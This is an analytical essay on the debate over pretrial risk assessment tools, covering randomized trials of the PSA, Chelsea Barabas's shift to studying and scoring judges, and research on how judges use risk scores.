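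The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had encouraged courts to adopt the tools, changed its mind. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, dated February 7, 2020, its staff wrote, "We were wrong." They had already opposed using scores to decide on detention, and now opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring. Their main reason was that the data reflect structural racism. They credited civil rights organizations, people affected by the system and researchers with raising these concerns roughly three years earlier, but named nobody, so it is hard to say how much the 2019 statement influenced the decision.

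The institute set out a fuller case in November 2020, and a group of criminologists and law professors challenged it in an open letter. The group's leaders, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, turned the letter into an article, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021), which lists 19 scholars who endorsed it, including Garrett and Rudin. They named the 2019 statement among the criticisms they were answering. They argued that judges, who often have only a few minutes per case, will assess risk with or without a tool, so tools should be compared with unaided judgment rather than with perfection.

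Defenders replied that the tools predict violence much better than chance. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about high-risk flags. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 is clearly better than chance, but Pollanen estimates that its high-risk label would be right only about 10 percent of the time if 3 percent of people have the outcome.

The disagreement was also narrower than the word "abolish" suggests. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin wanted a presumption of release and agreed with the institute that few people should be detained, and only after a proper hearing. Sandra Mayson, a law professor who endorsed the letter, had expressed a view much like Barabas's when she told The Intercept that the tools were good for general policy but "completely incapable of identifying a significant enough risk in an individual case" to justify detention.

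### Whether the tools changed who goes free

The signatories wrote that some places had seen better results after adopting a tool and others worse, and that nobody could tell whether the tool was responsible. New Jersey's jail population, for example, fell from 15,006 in 2012 to 7,937 in 2019, but the state adopted the PSA only in 2017, when it also nearly eliminated money bail. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research acknowledges that most studies have not isolated the tool's effect.

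Kentucky has required judges to consider risk scores since 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by Megan Stevenson that The Intercept described. More than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016, as judges returned to their old habits. The state switched from its own tool to the PSA in 2013, with no effect on release rates or racial disparities. The 2011 requirement was part of a larger reform package, so the tool may not have caused all of the initial increase.

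Desmarais, Monahan and Austin cited a review of 22 studies as evidence that the tools reduce detention. The review did find reductions in incarceration, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its authors considered more than half the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence weak.

Randomized trials can separate a tool's effects from those of the reforms around it. The first such trial of the PSA ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings and worked without them in the other half. Danser, Greiner and colleagues reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024) that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. The tool made decisions harsher for people with a new-arrest score of 5,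 reducing the share released without paying anything from 58 to 45 percent.

The changes had no detectable effect on time in jail, missed court dates, violent arrests or racial fairness. New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Danser and colleagues concluded that the tool "simply had no effect," which is somewhat too strong because the sample was limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it at 1,891 cases. With about half in each group, the margin of error on the difference in arrests is roughly 4 percentage points either way.

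Danser and colleagues offered two tentative explanations. First, the PSA did not classify risk well in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across scores. Second, bail itself seemed to make little difference, since they estimated that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released without payment but not if they had to post bail. The second explanation resembles Barabas's 2018 argument that a forecast can't improve outcomes if the available interventions don't work.

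A newer trial in four Utah counties gives the PSA's defenders more support. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests. Judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The published percentages add up to release without cash bail in 18.3 percent of cases when judges did not see the PSA and 23.6 percent when they did. In a sample this large, a difference of about 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

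Combining the published rearrest rates in the same way gives two-year rates of about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures don't show whether people spent less time in jail. Some defendants pay bail and leave, while others have no bail to pay but stay in jail for another reason, such as an earlier case.

The Utah judges were much stricter than the PSA. The tool recommended release without bail in about two thirds of cases, and judges who saw that recommendation still demanded bail in most of them. The PSA may have increased release there because judges who followed it even occasionally became more lenient. Where judges already release most people, the tool can't increase release as much, and its high scores can lead to stricter decisions.

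## 2020 onward: studying judges and refusing to build tools

The 2019 statement was about what risk assessment tools can measure and predict. In *Beyond Bias* (2020), an essay in a Georgetown law journal, Barabas argued that even a more accurate tool could reinforce a system that punishes too much. She dated an earlier draft April 25, 2019, about two months before the statement reached Illinois, so she probably held both views at once. The signatories may have kept to technical flaws because they were writing to courts.

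Barabas criticized trying to make the tools fair by choosing formal fairness measures or by adopting "managerialist standards," meaning best practices that keep a tool accurate, transparent and valid. She and her co-signatories had recommended much the same remedies to Massachusetts in 2017. She now thought these remedies didn't address the main questions of whether the tools reinforce the punitive practices behind unequal outcomes, and how official data make those practices look natural.

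Suppose a county has 100 jail beds and its judges always fill them. A perfectly fair tool could change who is jailed, but not how many people are. The PSA trials in Wisconsin and Utah offer conflicting evidence on whether real courts behave this way.

The essay ends by calling for an abolitionist understanding of criminal justice. Abolitionists want to dismantle prisons and policing rather than improve them. Barabas wanted this view to guide which problems researchers try to solve, what claims they base on existing data, and which missing data they collect.

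Anderson (2021), in *Reaction to* "Beyond Bias," accepted Barabas's criticism of the tools but not the abolitionism. Anderson, a law student and an editor at the same journal, complained that Barabas never explained how to put abolitionism into practice. She also expected it to need interviews and other qualitative data, which can be subjective and come from small samples. These are general problems with qualitative research, and Anderson doesn't show that they are worse here. But her position does show that a reader can accept the criticism without the abolitionism, since someone who wants to keep jails can still believe that judges detain too many people and that a score won't change this.

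### From auditing tools to studying judges

In *Refusal in Data Ethics*, Barabas (2022) traces her interest in judges to a failed collaboration. In 2016 she was on a team planning a platform for court administrators to check risk assessment tools for errors and bias. The team hoped that better tools would lead judges to release more people, and invited community organizers to help design the platform.

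The organizers declined. They said the main problem was that the tools measured the supposed risk of people awaiting trial and left a punitive courtroom culture unexamined, not that the scores were inaccurate or that judges ignored them. They pointed out that the same court data could show how judges make release decisions. The team eventually dropped the platform and built a model of judges.

Ethan Zuckerman gives a similar account in Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), writing that Barabas came to see modeling defendants as complicity in a wider injustice. He isn't an independent source, since the MIT Media Lab's *Chelsea Barabas Dissertation Defense* lists him on her thesis committee. Neither account dates the conversation, though Barabas places it "early on" in the project. In February 2018 she was still proposing tools to diagnose defendants. The organizers' argument may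 have taken a while to persuade her, or the later account may simplify what happened.

In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) based a research method on the experience. "Studying up" means researching people who hold power instead of those subject to it, and the phrase comes from anthropology, where it is associated with Laura Nader. Barabas and her co-authors urged algorithmic fairness researchers to do the same, using pretrial risk assessment as their case study.

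Barabas's legal argument for studying judges is that they increasingly depart from state and federal law, which treats detention before trial as a limited exception. If she is right, data on defendants alone can't explain why so many people are in jail. This extends a warning she and her co-authors gave in 2018, that researchers who leave policing out of their data will mistake its effects for traits of defendants. Leaving out judges could lead to the same mistake.

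### The model that scored judges

*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes how the team built its model, which predicted a judge's "Failure to Adhere" to the US Constitution, a play on the "failure to appear" in defendants' scores. A case counted as a failure if the judge set bail the defendant couldn't afford and the defendant stayed in jail for more than 48 hours.

Under local rules, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review the decision if the person was still in jail 24 hours later. The team therefore counted anyone still in jail on unaffordable bail after 48 hours as detained without due process.

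The court records came from an earlier study, which ended when the state decided that using its data to examine judges was too politically risky. The team reused the records and searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education. Courts don't collect these facts about judges, but some tools use the same kinds of facts about defendants to score them.

To find the facts most closely linked to the outcome, the team used a chi-squared test, which checks whether two things vary together more than chance would explain. It then compared several kinds of model, and a stochastic boosting machine performed best. This type of model builds a series of small decision trees from random samples of the data, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The predictive policing product HunchLab used the same type.

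The judge model had an AUC of 79 percent. The team called this "a substantial improvement" over tools that score defendants, citing 65 percent for COMPAS and 66.4 percent for the PSA. But the COMPAS figure is its accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly, which isn't comparable with an AUC. The error makes little practical difference because COMPAS's AUC is about the same as its accuracy.

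The difference in outcomes matters more. A bail decision comes within a day of arrest, and the court file holds much of what the judge knew. A new arrest or a missed hearing depends on events over the following months, so the judge's decision is very likely easier to predict.

A high AUC also doesn't show that the model has learned anything about judges. Imagine a court where every judge decides in exactly the same way, and 1,000 defendants have these outcomes:

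| | Held over 48 hours | Released sooner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious charge | 300 | 200 |
| Minor charge | 50 | 450 |

A model that knows only the charge would rank every serious case above every minor one. A random person from the first column faces a serious charge 86 percent of the time, and one from the second faces a minor charge 69 percent of the time. The model therefore ranks the pair correctly in 59 percent of comparisons and ties them in 36 percent. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.77, almost as high as the team's result, even though the judges are identical. The team said it had shared the model and each feature's contribution, which could help show whether its result reflected differences between the judges or between their cases.

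The 2019 signatories complained that a missed hearing isn't the same as flight, and this outcome has a similar flaw. Someone who stays in jail beyond 48 hours hasn't necessarily suffered a constitutional violation. The judge may have held the required review and lawfully left the bail unchanged, or the family may have needed three days to raise the money.

The model is therefore best read as a demonstration. Its name mirrors the courts' term, and nobody would seriously discipline a judge for being unmarried. Barabas describes the goal as shifting the conversation towards the accountability of powerful people. The model would be open to many of the 2019 doubts about prediction if it were used as a working tool, but as a demonstration it is consistent with them, since it lets judges see what it is like to be scored on crude data.

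One objection from 2019, however, does not apply to studies of judges. The signatories said that criminal records measure official behavior as well as crime, and a study of judges needs to measure official behavior. But such a study rarely needs a forecast, because a court could simply publish the rate at which a judge's decisions lead to detention. If a judge has made 400 bail decisions and 30 percent led to detention beyond 48 hours, the margin of error on that rate is about 4.5 percentage points.

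Others have since tried both approaches. In 2022, Mikaela Meyer, Aaron Horowitz, Erica Marshall and Kristian Lum built a model in the same spirit, which estimates a federal defendant's risk of an especially long sentence from factors that should be legally irrelevant. The advocacy group Scrutinize instead examined past decisions in more than 48,000 New York City cases. It concluded that a very small group of judges accounted for a disproportionate share of jailing, according to Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate*, and recommended removing the harshest from criminal cases.

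Comparing judges fairly requires some evidence that they hear similar cases. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the nearly random assignment of New York City judges to estimate how often white and Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. They attributed two thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, and found evidence of both racial bias and reliance on group averages. Their work strongly supports studying judges, but it also complicates the choice between studying "up" and "down," because the researchers had to estimate defendants' risk to show what judges were doing wrong.

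### Refusal and the case for harm reduction

In her later work, Barabas treats refusing to build a tool or run a study as the first step towards asking a different question. She calls this refusal "a beginning that starts with an end." She mainly addresses engineers and academics whose skills officials want, because the people in the data usually cannot opt out.

For example, a state court official suggested that her team use court data to evaluate electronic monitoring, and the team saw this as a step towards getting other data it wanted. The team consulted James Kilgore, who researches and campaigns against monitoring. He had criticized a widely cited study that matched monitored people with similar unmonitored people on 122 recorded characteristics but left out employment, housing and the strictness of the supervising officer. The team turned the project down, largely because it feared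 that such limited data would hide the harm done by monitoring. The study Kilgore criticized appears to be the Florida one that Barabas and her co-authors had cited in 2018 as evidence that monitoring reduced crime.

Kilgore's criticism is sound, but it is also a reason to collect better data or run a trial, and by 2022 Barabas was wary of trials too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, bail funds contacted her about a trial by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab that tested whether having a lawyer at the first hearing made release more likely. She agreed with critics who said the lab was studying a benefit that evidence had already shown, while people in jail were exposed to the virus. She also cited Katy Naples-Mitchell of Harvard's Houston Institute, who said officials demand far more proof before reducing policing and incarceration than before expanding them.

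These are good reasons not to withhold lawyers for an experiment, but weaker reasons to distrust trials in general. Jim Greiner, the lab's director, also co-authored the Dane County trial study, which is some of the best evidence that the PSA can leave outcomes unchanged. Barabas's claim that the tools have had little effect on judges would be harder to support without that trial.

The main objection to refusal is that building tools could reduce harm. Judges will keep deciding whom to jail whether or not anyone builds a tool, and less careful researchers may replace careful ones who withdraw. Zuckerman raises this objection using the example of architects. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement, even though designers who care less about human rights might do the work instead.

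Courts that don't use a tool still face some of the same problems. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) points out that guidelines for bail and sentencing also use criminal history and arrest records. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm*, the study of New York defendants that both sides cited in 2019, concluded that ordinary practice "often" fails to assess risk accurately or to reduce unnecessary detention.

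Barabas's answer draws on the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who distinguishes "reformist reforms," which widen the system's control over people, from changes that don't create new obstacles to dismantling it. Barabas puts much data-driven reform in the first group because it makes the system run more smoothly and directs money and attention away from alternatives. Zuckerman adds that Sharlyn Grace, an Illinois lawyer and organizer, believes abolition requires people to "shrink the system now," while they still lack the power to end it.

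Some tools might meet that standard, though. In the Utah trial, judges who saw the PSA released somewhat more people without cash bail. If this meant that fewer people sat in jail, the tool shrank the system a little. An abolitionist could reply that the tool also made the remaining detention look scientific and therefore harder to end. That is possible, but it is a prediction about politics, and Barabas supports it with historical parallels rather than a test. Her answer is more convincing when a tool has no measurable benefit.

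Barabas still sees a role for data work. In 2018 CourtWatch MA, a community project, began recording what judges and prosecutors did in Massachusetts courtrooms. Visitors couldn't bring in phones or computers, so observers took notes by hand. Barabas helped set up data entry and recruit students to type them up. The project partly answers Anderson's complaint about practicality. Anderson also worried that people change their behavior when observed, but for court watchers this could be an advantage.

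By her 2023 MIT thesis, *Uninventing Carceral Technology*, Barabas wanted to change computing so thoroughly that "harmful algorithms are no longer created." The thesis seems to be her latest extended statement on the subject. Her website describes more recent work with the Edgelands Institute in Houston and with a coalition against technology that criminalizes students.

### How judges use the scores

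Some defenders of the tools also argue that the debate has neglected how judges and others use risk assessment in practice. Garrett and Monahan, who both signed the 2020 defense of pretrial tools, make this argument in *Judging Risk*.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges used the scores selectively. A judge with no time to read a file might go straight to the score. Another routinely dismissed scores that seemed too high, such as one for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack and a long record. The same judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

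Judges also used scores to deflect blame. They feared news coverage of a released defendant who later hurt someone, but saw no similar public reaction when they jailed a low-risk person. This supports Barabas's view that pressures on judges drive detention, and that a score can make a harsh decision look objective.

Esthappan's summary emphasizes this use of scores to justify punishment, but one judge admitted citing the score to defend leniency when a victim wanted someone locked up and the judge preferred to set a bond. Interviews can't establish which use is more common, and 34 of the 61 judges who handled these hearings didn't take part.

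A Kentucky example suggests that this kind of cover matters. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Judges may have found it easier to release someone when an official document recommended it. But the effect can disappear under pressure. Esthappan cites *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which found that judges more often overrode the tool with harsher decisions after a released defendant in an unrelated local case was arrested for a violent crime.

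Judges have also varied in how they use sentencing tools. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that risk scores led judges to give high-risk defendants longer sentences and low-risk defendants shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) reported that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool.

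The most useful evidence for Barabas's argument comes from New York City, where judges receive recommendations from a tool that estimates how likely people are to return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, by Goh, Rempel and Weill, compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The largest racial gaps that the news site Hell Gate highlighted in *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* were in violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance. The Data Collaborative for Justice, which published the study, reports that judges followed this recommendation for 43 percent of white people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and a smaller share of Black people. Judges set bail or ordered detention for 29 percent of white, 39 percent of Hispanic and 44 percent of Black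 defendants.

Goh and her colleagues linked the gap to double counting. The tool's recommendation already accounts for criminal history and living situation, but judges were less likely to follow it when someone had an old conviction, a past warrant or no stable home. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* similarly reports that judges penalized criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. Judges also differed greatly in how often they followed release recommendations. Fifteen percent followed them less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent.

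These findings support Barabas's decision to study judges. They also give the tool's defenders a good reason to keep it, because its recommendations let Goh and her colleagues compare how judges treated people it had rated suitable for release. Weill told the Davis Vanguard, in *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), that more consistent use of the tool would make outcomes depend less on which judge hears a case.

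The study is limited because the researchers didn't watch the hearings or ask judges for their reasons. Judges may have known relevant facts that weren't among the tool's inputs, especially in violent cases. If judges followed the tool more closely, the gap would disappear among people it recommends for release, but not necessarily among all defendants, because the tool may recommend release less often for some groups.
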